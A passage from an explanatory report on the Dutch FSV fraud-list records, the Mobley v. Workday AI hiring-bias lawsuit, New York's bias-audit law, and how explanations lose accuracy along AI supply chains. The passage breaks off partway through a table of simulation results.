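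Around 4,500 employees, including debt collectors and criminal investigators, could consult the list in its early years. The software kept no log of who viewed, changed or exported an entry, so nobody can now establish which officials looked up a parent before making a decision about her. Staff could export entries to Excel, and investigators later found more than 25 such extracts on a drive that the benefits office had described as clean.

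The tax administration switched FSV off on 27 February 2020, after journalists began asking about it. The same day, it deleted every signal entered before 2014, more than half of the total, applying a seven-year limit on keeping such data. It later concluded that the limit for most signals was twelve years, which meant it had deleted many of them too early. The data protection authority used a surviving backup, but the consultancy KPMG, which studied the list for the finance ministry in 2020, worked from the reduced version, so their counts of entries mentioning a person's nationality differ. KPMG established that a listing could lead to closer supervision and financial harm, but not how often it did.

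### One tick with two meanings

The ministry next asked how being on the list had affected people. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) examined the 9,084 people whom the benefits office had registered between 2014 and 2019. The consultants drew a sample of 450, followed each case through the office's systems and scaled up the results to the whole group. They did not judge whether any suspicion had been correct.

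Their clearest example of harm concerns another box on the form, marked "1x1". The benefits office ticked it for 4,108 people, or 45 per cent, to signal possible fraud. The debt collection department read the tick as proven fraud, and could then refuse a repayment plan based on what the person could afford. Without such a plan, the mother in the example would have had 24 months to repay her €9,000, at €375 a month, whatever her income. An earlier draft, PwC's *Effecten Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening op toeslaggerechtigden* (2021), says the collectors' instructions for 2014 listed an FSV registration as a ground for refusing debt relief.

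Each department could have explained its use of the box, but the harm arose from the interaction between departments, and no model was involved. About 1,000 people had both the tick and a refusal, but PwC could not fully prove that the tick had caused these refusals, because other reasons might have been decisive. In an individual case, a collector's note giving the reason would have shown whether the tick was the cause.

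### What was missing from 450 files

The benefits office had no single file for each person, so PwC's consultants had to assemble one from about ten separate systems before they could study it. They solved this problem of dispersed records with access to all the systems and a good deal of work. The office's own staff seldom had such a complete view when they made their decisions.

Staff were supposed to make up to four decisions on a case: whether the signal deserved investigation, whether the person was entitled to the benefit, whether any error was deliberate or grossly negligent, and whether the person was to blame for the resulting debt. PwC found that in practice cases took dozens of routes. Some documents had never been written or kept, so joining the systems could not supply them.

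| What happened | What the files lacked | Estimated number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The office registered a signal | Any conclusion about entitlement | 2,100 of 9,084 |
| The office decided that a benefit was unlawful | A case report explaining why | 4,000 of 5,800 |
| The office blamed someone for the debt, alleging intent or gross negligence | A case report or equivalent document | 1,000 |
| A person sent in evidence | Any reply from the office | 500 of 2,300 |
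| The office stopped a benefit on the day it registered the signal | Any earlier investigation | 250 |

"Unlawful" here meant only that the person had no right to the benefit or had received too much, which could happen when someone reported a change of income late. Of these decisions, 68 per cent had no case report to show what had gone wrong. Many of the reports that did exist had revised the first judgement in the person's favour, so some people without a report may have repaid too much, but nobody can tell which ones without the missing reasoning.

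The figure for unanswered evidence is probably too low, because the consultants could not count documents that nobody had registered. Some people said they had sent or handed over documents that did not appear in the office's systems. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one lost receipt could cost a family a whole year's benefit.

About half of the 9,084 people were on a watch list, so staff manually checked every new application or change. The surviving dates show that these people stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years. Around 400 remained on it after the office had concluded that their benefits were lawful.

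### Searching for reasons afterwards

In 2021 parliament asked the government to tell everyone on the FSV list why they were there. The government admitted to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house, that in many cases it did not know. About 100,000 entries had been transferred from the older system without a traceable record of their origin. Many newer entries listed the source only as "other".

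By the government's figure, the origins of a little under a fifth of all entries were lost. The true share could be higher, because the data protection authority's yearly totals include 215,686 signals from before 2013, all of which must have come from the older system.

The tax administration then tried to recover the reasons from what staff had typed into the comment fields. The Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan* describes the method. Specialists drew up 3,848 search terms, including misspellings, and ran them over about 340,000 registrations. Software found 79 per cent of the reasons and staff found the rest by reading. Doing everything by hand would have taken about 25,000 working hours. The team checked 25 samples of the results, aiming for at least 95 per cent accuracy. Five samples fell short at first, mostly because the search had missed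 reasons, and the team corrected them.

For 17,641 letters, the best available reason was "Dagboek PIT", the name of the older system. These people were in effect told that they were on the list because they had been on a previous list. Further research found a real reason for 2,124 of these registrations, leaving about 15,500 without one, or roughly 6 per cent of the 258,731 people who had received a letter about reasons by spring 2023.

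Six per cent is much better than the government's first admission suggested, but the figure depends on a broad definition of a reason. The most common reason was a tax deduction for healthcare costs (48,796 cases). Among benefits, it was a difference between the hours of childcare claimed and the hours allowed (9,511 cases). Such reasons identify the part of the form that attracted attention, but not the threshold, rule or official's judgement that made one claim suspicious when others like it were not. The Belastingdienst's *Eindverslag MM1 & MM2* (2023), the final report on the letters, concedes that FSV held only the signal, not the reason for it or what happened next.

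The same gap appeared in the registrations of businesses. Most came from automatic selection of incoming returns, but PwC's researchers could not trace which selection data the tax administration had used, according to the trade publication Nextens. Officials told the Tweede Kamer that they had drawn a sample from a further group of 17,400 corrected tax returns to find out whether they could feasibly establish a proper tax reason for each selection.

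Where even the comment fields gave no reason, the records are lost and not merely dispersed or withheld.

### Would explaining the model have helped?

Much of the public debate has concerned the risk model, though Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls it a small but important part of the scandal. The model was technically opaque because the staff who received its scores could not see what had produced them. Without an explanation, a caseworker had reason to suspect the whole application but did not know what to check or ask about.

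Recording the grounds for suspicion might also have exposed discrimination sooner. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported Amnesty's finding that the model used Dutch citizenship as a yes-or-no input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the tax office was on average up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

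Both findings came afterwards, from the model's inputs and from records of whom the office had selected. Researchers could therefore show a pattern across thousands of parents even where nobody could reconstruct why a caseworker had ruled against a particular parent. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did not need individual histories either. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for its discriminatory handling of data on dual nationality, and another €3.7 million for the FSV list in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022).

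A parent given an explanation of the score would have learned only why the office had chosen her application for a check, which was well worth knowing if her nationality was involved. She would still not have learned why a caseworker then decided against her, what had happened to her receipts, or why she lost the entire benefit over a small gap in her payments. Missing information did not cause the loss of the entire benefit, since the rule requiring it was known and the courts had approved it.

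Risk scores may have played no part in some parents' cases. PwC concluded that, as far as anyone knew, the benefits office did not feed the FSV list into the risk model or register people because of their scores. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, however, cites a government statement that officials used FSV in 2013 to fill the model initially. It also says the signals in the database included benefit applications picked out by selection rules.

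The first difference may be a matter of dates, because the PwC study covered the period from 2014. The second is harder to reconcile, unless the selection rules were separate from the model. If unverified tips did help to set up a self-learning system, they could have influenced later scores, though nobody has shown how much. A technical explanation of a score would list the inputs that raised it, but would not normally reveal that some of the original training examples came from a list of unchecked suspicions.

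### Paying people without knowing what happened

The government largely stopped requiring that parents' cases be reconstructed before it compensated them. In December 2020 it promised €30,000 to every affected parent, whatever the exact loss, and officials apply only a light test of whether the parent was a victim. Parents with larger losses can claim further compensation, but they must show that those losses are plausible, which the missing files again make difficult.

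The government treated people on the FSV list less generously. It told parliament that being on the list did not automatically mean that someone had suffered damage (Concerndirectie Uitvoerings- en Handhavingsbeleid, *Feitelijke vragen over brief Vormgeving tegemoetkoming FSV*, 2022). A later letter to the Tweede Kamer confirmed that the government would compensate people only where their registration had had an effect. This requires the kind of causal finding that PwC could not make with certainty for the 1,000 people whom the collectors had refused.

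The tax administration made these findings largely by computer. Its directorates supplied data from their own systems, and software applied a series of decision rules to each listed person, as the Belastingdienst's *Tweede fase in onderzoek gevolgen FSV registratie* explains. The three possible results were no consequences, consequences with an explanation unrelated to FSV, and consequences of the listing. The government planned to write to 220,000 people to tell them they were in one of the first two groups, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer.

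The method can find a refusal or correction that a system recorded, but not an official who read an entry and then treated someone more harshly, because FSV kept no log of who had read what. For some of the 220,000, "no consequences" may mean only that none were recorded. The tax administration acknowledged this kind of gap for at least one small group. Slides from the Belastingdienst (2023) describe 385 people under review and a "consequence unknown" letter for those whose cases nobody could investigate.

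In January 2025, almost five years after the list was switched off, officials were still working out a policy for people who had suffered some of the less common effects. They also had no address for 1,449 people they owed a letter.

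## Mobley v. Workday and the divided records of automated hiring

In the Australian and Dutch cases, the government held nearly all the surviving records. When employers use AI to screen job applicants, several businesses usually hold the records, and contracts or legal privilege can stop an applicant from combining them. Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit against a California software company, is a detailed example.

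Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and, by his account, was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Mobley and the people who have since joined him allege that Workday's AI features put Black, older, female and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. Workday denies this. No court has yet decided whether the features discriminate, and much of the dispute so far has been about who has the relevant records and who must hand them over.

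### From application to rejection

An applicant usually begins by uploading a résumé. Software called a parser extracts skills, job titles and dates into separate fields. A matching or ranking feature compares these with the job posting. The employer's settings determine whether that feature is on and what its results affect, such as the order in which applications appear. A recruiter then reads some or all of the applications and decides whom to reject. The parts of this system often come from different vendors, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026).

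The applicant sees only the rejection. The parser may have missed a qualification, the matching feature may have given a low score, the employer may have excluded everyone without a certain licence, or the recruiter may have preferred someone else. Most applications would have failed even without AI, since employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made about 27 million job offers, roughly one for every 13 applications.

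The plaintiffs challenge three features. The descriptions below follow the court's definitions, which Favro, in *AI Governance*, quotes.

| Feature | What it does | Who built it |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate Skills Match** | Estimates how far an applicant's skills match the role | Workday |
| **Spotlight** | Helps recruiters assess how well an application matches the job requirements | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 |
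| **Fetch** | Suggests people for open jobs, including past applicants | HiredScore |

Workday supplies all three, but it maintains that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes Workday's account of Candidate Skills Match, which reports its result to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as "pending" or "unable to score". One employer might never open an application marked "low", while another might ignore the labels. Fetch is even harder for an applicant to notice, because someone it doesn't suggest for a job may never hear that the job existed.

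In 2025 the parties also argued about another product, Workday Assessment Connector. Mobley alleged that it learned which kinds of candidate an employer disfavoured and then recommended fewer of them. Workday's lawyers replied, without introducing evidence, that the product only connected employers to other companies' AI tools. If they are right, some applicants' scores came from a company that neither the employer's website nor Workday's name would have led them to.

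### Can the software company be liable?

American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. In July 2024 it let a revised version proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The court found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

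The court contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview anyone over a certain age, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the employer alone had chosen the criterion. Workday's liability as an agent therefore depends on whether its software took part in the decision or only applied the employer's rule, which could differ from one employer to the next.

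Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using the disparate impact theory in its enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). That leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs, who have no powers like the royal commission's and must ask a judge to order each reluctant party to hand over its records.

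On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary certification to a collective action on the age claim. This let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join. At this stage the plaintiffs needed only a plausible case that they were in a similar position, and Workday could challenge the group again after both sides had exchanged evidence. To belong, a person must have applied since 24 September 2020 and meet three conditions:

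- Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The software passed that result to the employer or rejected the application automatically.

Workday objected that nobody could qualify, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin replied that a "low" score could count as the denial of a recommendation, and left the parties to work out whether a "good" or "fair" score would too. Workday also warned that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the period. Lin answered that this would only mean Workday was accused of discriminating against many people.

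Applicants had no obvious way to tell which employers had switched on the AI features. The plaintiffs proposed letting people pick the employers they had applied to from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday objected that releasing the list could harm its customers and its own competitive position. In August 2025 Lin settled on a compromise, as HR Dive reported. Workday would give a list of the employers that had enabled AI features to an outside administrator, who would use it to check applicants' eligibility to join. The administrator could compare the two sides' withheld records without showing either side the other's, but could establish only that an employer had used a feature, not that the feature had scored a particular person.

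In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, since the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and operated the tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that an agent can be liable only if its customers are. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that Lin disagreed. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. The plaintiffs therefore need not prove that each employer broke California law to hold Workday liable, though they must still prove what Workday's software did.

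In the same ruling, Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it had used the challenged procedures to hire its own staff. She struck it because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it, and did not decide whether it had merit. In July she refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

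### Why the plaintiffs could not get the records

The plaintiffs made slow progress in discovery, the pretrial process in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In January 2026, a week before they were due to ask for class certification, they requested six more months, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). They blamed Workday for producing evidence late and incompletely. Lin was more critical of the plaintiffs' lawyers, and Law360 reported her as saying the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel". Some gaps in the plaintiffs' case may therefore exist because their lawyers did not pursue evidence in time, and not only because Workday declined to provide it.

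Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided the main disputes on 29 May 2026. The plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests of its own software. Workday replied that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, covered all three. The plaintiffs answered that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts, and that code written by data scientists is engineering work.

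Beeler sided with Workday because its lawyers had selected the data for the tests in order to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler relied on an earlier case that distinguished raw data from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, which can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Raw applicant data would not become privileged this way, but the plaintiffs would have to obtain it and run their own tests.

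The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege. It had advertised its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", had shown some 2023 test data for Spotlight to an outside auditor and, they alleged, had failed to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Beeler rejected the argument and ruled, on the fact sheet, that a company can mention outside court that it tests for bias without having to disclose the tests. Workday might have to disclose them if it told the court that they had found no bias. If the allegation about the audit data is correct, some evidence has been lost, in addition to what Workday has withheld.

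The plaintiffs also asked Workday for its customers' applicant data. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Workday hosts the data on its own systems, but its subscription agreement makes each employer the owner, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The agreement also requires Workday to keep the data confidential unless the law compels disclosure, which customers may ask a court to prevent.

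Beeler held that Workday did not control the data because it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the agreement lets Workday disclose data under a court order, but that this exception was not enough. The result is close to circular, because the court declined to issue the order that would have allowed Workday to produce the data.

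A year earlier, Lin had cited the same exception in concluding that Workday could probably obtain enough data to notify potential plaintiffs. The two rulings are compatible, since finding people to notify is a different task from producing evidence about them. Together, though, they suggest that the obstacle is legal rather than technical.

The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed third parties for evidence. Beeler observed that some of these third parties had said the plaintiffs should seek the data from Workday instead. She encouraged the parties to work together on the problem.

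The plaintiffs won access to Workday's EEO-1 reports and its documents for the federal contractor compliance office, which cover the make-up of its own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so Beeler considered these records relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicant data because they count the people Workday employs, and testing for disparate impact requires data on who applied and who dropped out at each stage.

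The plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn Beeler's order. On 15 June she set a date for Workday to respond on whether it had possession of the data, which Rule 34 treats separately from control. On 24 June she called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh. The firm, which writes for defence lawyers, recommends that companies set up their bias tests in the same way, with lawyers choosing the data from the start.

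The records are withheld, though not necessarily because anyone behaved improperly. An employer has good reason to protect job applicants' privacy by barring its software supplier from sharing their personal details, but the same contract clause makes it harder for applicants to find out whether the software treated them fairly. The plaintiffs could still subpoena individual employers, but they would have to subpoena many companies, each with its own lawyers and software settings.

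### Were the 15,000 people ever scored?

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could lead it to favour applicants who resemble current employees. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also point to the speed of some rejections as a sign that software, not a person, made the decision. A rejection within hours suggests automation, but a simple rule set by the employer could produce one just as quickly, and under the court's spreadsheet reasoning Workday would not be liable for that.

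Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the new classes. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and argues that two companies built the three features, trained them on different data and left each customer to configure them. It maintains that a court could decide only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

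In the other filing, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications, and that none has shown an injury traceable to Workday. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

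The comparison is a fair objection to inferring from a rejection that Workday's AI was responsible. Fewer than one in five of those employers had enabled a feature, so on these figures a randomly chosen applicant would more often than not have applied to employers where the features were off. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the features had no effect, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, wherever they applied. Finding out whether a feature made rejection more likely would require comparing rejection rates among all applicants to similar jobs, including successful ones, and the plaintiffs failed to get that applicant data from Workday.

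A similar difficulty affects Workday's point that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in discovery do not record it. In 2025 Lin had expected graduation years or employment histories to substitute for age in many cases. Without them, a judge can infer little from the lack of an age analysis about whether the software disadvantages older people.

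Workday confirmed to the court in 2025 that, if a customer agreed, it could identify the score Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant, so for at least that feature, someone could probably establish who was scored. Workday's statement that there is "no evidence" refers to what the plaintiffs have been able to put before the court. Workday's own records might support either side if its customers let it open them.

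The plaintiffs had already responded to similar objections in *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Providing Notice of Collective Action*, filed before the 2025 certification. They argued that neither the merits of the claim nor evidence from before discovery was relevant to whether applicants were in a similar position, and they called Workday's supporting declaration "self-serving". They also argued that an applicant's qualifications did not matter, because a disparate impact claim concerns the system and not the individual.

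Lin largely agreed at the time. She wrote that the question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40 has one answer for the whole group, even if some employers rely on the scores more than others. But she was applying a lenient standard meant for an early stage. The court will now examine the evidence more closely, and the argument that proof can wait until after discovery is less useful once discovery is over. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

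### Two filters that pass separately and fail together

Even if the plaintiffs obtained all of Workday's bias tests and every result was good, that would not settle whether the hiring process was fair. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's threshold may each appear unbiased alone yet discriminate in combination. They base this on a review of research and regulation, not on measurements of a working system, but simple arithmetic shows that such discrimination is possible.

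American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They treat a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. A vendor's matching feature removes some of them, and a filter set by the employer removes some of the rest.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
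|---|---|---|---|
| Matching feature | 800 of 1,000 pass (80%) | 680 of 1,000 pass (68%) | 0.85 |
| Employer's filter | 400 of 800 pass (50%) | 289 of 680 pass (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 400 of 1,000 pass (40%) | 289 of 1,000 pass (28.9%) | 0.72 |

Each filter passes the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.85, but the whole process fails it because the ratios multiply to about 0.72. A third such filter would lower the result to about 0.61. The vendor and the employer could each publish accurate test results showing that their own part met the standard.

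Removing either filter would bring the ratio back to 0.85, provided the other's pass rates stayed the same. The vendor and the employer can therefore each say, correctly, that the process would have passed without the other's filter, and the numbers do not determine which of them should change. The employer usually cannot alter the vendor's model, and the vendor cannot alter the employer's settings. Sharma and Molamohammadi call this "remediation convolution," in which one organization has the legal duty to fix a problem, another has the technical means, and neither is obliged to coordinate with the other.

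Two filters can together produce a disparity even when each one, tested alone, passes both groups at the same rate. Suppose the vendor tests its feature on all 2,000 applicants, the employer tests its filter on the same people, and each test passes 500 from each group. In group A, mostly the same people pass both filters, so 400 get through. In group B, there is less overlap, and only 250 get through. The ratio is 1 for each filter alone, but 250 ÷ 400, or about 0.63, for the combination.

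The employer would have found the disparity in this last example if it had tested its filter only on people who had already passed the vendor's. Among those people, 400 of 500 from group A would have passed, compared with 250 of 500 from group B. Testing each filter on the people who actually reach it avoids this mistake, but it requires the vendor's and the employer's results for the same people.

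Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that even if all the parties cooperated fully, none would see enough to audit the combined system. That seems too strong for detecting bias, because an auditor who knew each applicant's group and the stage at which each dropped out could calculate every ratio in the table without examining the model. The argument is more convincing for identifying causes, especially after time has passed. Parsers, models and thresholds keep changing, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may not keep old versions of a model and employers may not log their settings. An auditor who arrives a year later could find a disparity in the totals but be unable to rerun the process that produced it.

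### New York's attempt to require audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first American law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool must have it audited every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law puts these duties only on the employer. The vendor is often the only party that knows how the tool works, but it can cite trade secrets to refuse to take part in an audit. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed may also control applicant data that the auditor needs, and they have no obligation to share it.

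Few audits have appeared. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5 per cent of employers posting the required reports, which the research calls "null compliance". Some of the other 95 per cent may not have broken the law, because they may not have used a tool that it covers. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish these employers from those that ignore the law, since neither group publishes anything.

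Existing audits have often been of limited use. An analysis of 116 of them found missing demographic data, opaque methods and poorly chosen measures. Some reported the demographics of the candidates who advanced, but not whether the tool had removed qualified people from one group more often than from another. The law is also unclear about what "the automated tool" includes when an employer combines a parser, a matching feature and a threshold. In the first example above, an employer could have only the matching feature audited and publish a ratio of 0.85, even though the ratio for the whole process was 0.72. Even the lower ratio would not automatically breach the law, which requires an audit but does not define how large a difference is unacceptable.

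The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In a December 2025 audit, however, the state comptroller faulted the city's enforcement of the law (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Enforcement is difficult partly because regulators depend heavily on complaints from applicants and reports from the companies they regulate. Applicants who do not know that software scored them, often because they received no notice, have little reason to complain.

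Older employment law gives employers a stronger reason to keep records. Federal and state rules already require them to preserve application records, and CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, a court or agency may infer that there was some. This inference helps less in a case like Mobley's, where the evidence may well exist but belongs to employers who are not defendants. According to Mills, Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, though the applicant still has to prove that discrimination occurred.

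## What happens to explanations passed from one firm to the next

In the Workday case, contracts and legal privilege kept the companies' records apart. Companies that cannot share records might share explanations instead. Each would explain its part of a decision to the next company in the chain, and the last would combine these explanations into one answer for the applicant. Nobody would have to disclose a model or a database. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines this arrangement with a theorem and a simulation, and concludes that the combined explanation becomes less reliable as the chain grows. That conclusion depends heavily on how each company produces its explanation.

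### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues represent an AI supply chain as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or dataset, labelled with the organization that owns it, and each arrow runs from one component to another that depends on it. A component's parents are the ones it depends on directly, and its ancestors also include everything further back. In one example, a tool that reads scanned pages feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model that predicts a candidate's quality, which feeds a hiring tool.

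If the owner of a component can see m steps back, interactions between ancestors more than m steps away are hidden. This makes the accountability horizon measurable. Suppose a company buys a base model from one supplier and adapts it with data from another, not knowing that the data supplier drew on the same collection the model's developer used for training. The adapted model may be overconfident about cases that appear in both sets of data, and the company has no reason to check.

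In that example the company knows the data supplier, so only one of the two interacting components is unseen. The definition works better if it covers any interaction with at least one unseen component. Distance is also only a rough guide to what a firm can see. A company may know which famous base model is four steps back, but not which data-labelling firm its own supplier hired.

Later papers have mostly adopted the graph model, and no one seems to have tested the theorem on a real chain of companies. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes hidden interactions as a systemic risk, but adds that sparse data limit attempts to map the chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers and used software to extract relationships among about 9,700 organizations from more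 than 13,000 public documents. Their map leaves out private deals. It shows who supplies or finances whom, but not how many models handle a particular job application, which is the number that matters for the theorem.

### Multiplying slopes

The theorem concerns local linear explanations, which describe how much a model's output moves when each input moves slightly. To estimate one, a firm makes many small random changes to an applicant's data, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits the straight-line relationship that best predicts the changes in output. For a model g and an input z, it looks for the slopes W that minimize the average of

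‖g(z + δu) − g(z) − δWᵀu‖²

where u is a random change and δ sets its size. The published formula omits the δ before W, but without it W would shrink to zero as the changes got smaller, and the rest of the argument needs W to approach the model's true slopes. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, works in roughly this way.

When one firm's output is another's input, the firms can combine their explanations using the chain rule from calculus, which means multiplying the slopes of their models. If a model has several suppliers, its owner multiplies the slopes for each supplier and adds the results.

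Suppose one more year of experience adds 2 points to a parsing company's skills score, and each of those points adds 3 points to a ranking company's suitability score. One more year then adds 2 × 3 = 6 points of suitability. If each company overstates the effect on its own score by 10 per cent, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26 points, which is 21 per cent too high. With the same overstatement at each of five stages, the combined estimate is 61 per cent too high, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

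Errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose that each firm's error is independent of the others, averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 per cent. After five stages the standard deviation of the combined error is

√(1.01⁵ − 1) ≈ 0.23

or about 23 per cent. Ten stages would raise it to 32 per cent, whereas a consistent 10 per cent overstatement would reach 159 per cent. It therefore matters a great deal whether the firms' errors lean the same way. They might, for example, if the firms used the same explanation software with the same default settings.

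### What the theorem establishes

Theorem 1 applies to a single line of d models, each of which feeds the next. It sets an upper limit on the expected squared error of the explanation that the last firm gives:

Final error ≤ C₃ᵈ⁻¹ × (error of the firm furthest upstream) + C₄ × (1 + C₃ + … + C₃ᵈ⁻²)

The first part of the limit is the original error, magnified at each later stage, and the rest is the error that later firms add. The proof gives C₃ = C₁ + kσ² and C₄ = C₂kσ², where C₁ is a ceiling on the squared slope of any one stage, C₂ is a ceiling on the squared size of the true explanations that firms pass on, k is the number of values each model outputs, and σ² is the variance of each firm's own error. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain only if C₃ is above 1. If each stage damps changes enough to keep C₃ below 1, the limit levels off as the chain gets longer.

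The proof assumes that the models are smooth, their slopes stay within fixed limits, and the changes to the inputs are vanishingly small. It also assumes that each firm's errors are random, average zero and are independent of everything upstream, and that the accumulated error averages zero. With one output per model, true slopes of 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives exactly the 23 per cent calculated above.

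Other slopes give a less obvious result. The table keeps σ at 0.1 for each of five stages and changes only the true slope.

| True slope at each stage | True combined slope | Typical error | Error as a share of the true slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 23% |
| 2 | 32 | 3.6 | 11% |

The steepest chain has by far the largest error, mostly because its true slope is also larger. Relative to that slope, its explanation is the most accurate of the three. The theorem limits the absolute error, so explanations do not necessarily become exponentially less trustworthy when that limit grows exponentially.

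Hopkins and colleagues add that the bound is tight, meaning that the error reaches it in some cases. In their example, every stage multiplies its inputs by the same constant while the true explanation stays the same size throughout, which is possible only if the constant is 1. The example shows that the bound is tight in that case, but not for steeper chains.

In another of their illustrations, more relevant to applicants, every model in the chain passes its inputs on unchanged, so all the inputs matter equally. But the errors build up separately for each input, so the combined explanation ranks some above others. With an error of 10 per cent at each of five stages, two equally important qualifications would typically appear to differ in importance by around 30 per cent.

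The assumption of smoothness excludes one of the most common steps in automated decisions, the cut-off. If the refused loan applicant scored 60 and the threshold was 65, a slight change in her income would not have altered the decision, so the slope of that step is zero. Multiplying the other slopes by zero gives zero, so the combined explanation would imply that nothing about her mattered.

Branching causes a similar problem, because a slope cannot describe a switch from one set of components to another. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. An outside service classifies the message as a crisis, which brings in further components and ends in a formal report. If the service had not classified it as a crisis, different components would have handled the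 message.

### The simulation

Hopkins and colleagues built trees of small neural networks to see what happens when models have several suppliers. They varied the trees' depth and width (the number of suppliers per model). Each network had three layers and received an artificial person's 12 features along with its suppliers' outputs. Networks further upstream were larger and trained on more data. The data were random points in two clusters, labelled by a randomly chosen formula.

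The researchers ran 50 trials with 100 inputs each. For every input, they computed an "end-to-end" explanation by running LIME on the whole tree, and a "supply-chain" explanation by combining the explanations of the separate networks. LIME used 50 or 100 altered copies each time.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Cosine similarity** | Whether the two explanations point in the same direction | Fell as trees became deeper and wider |
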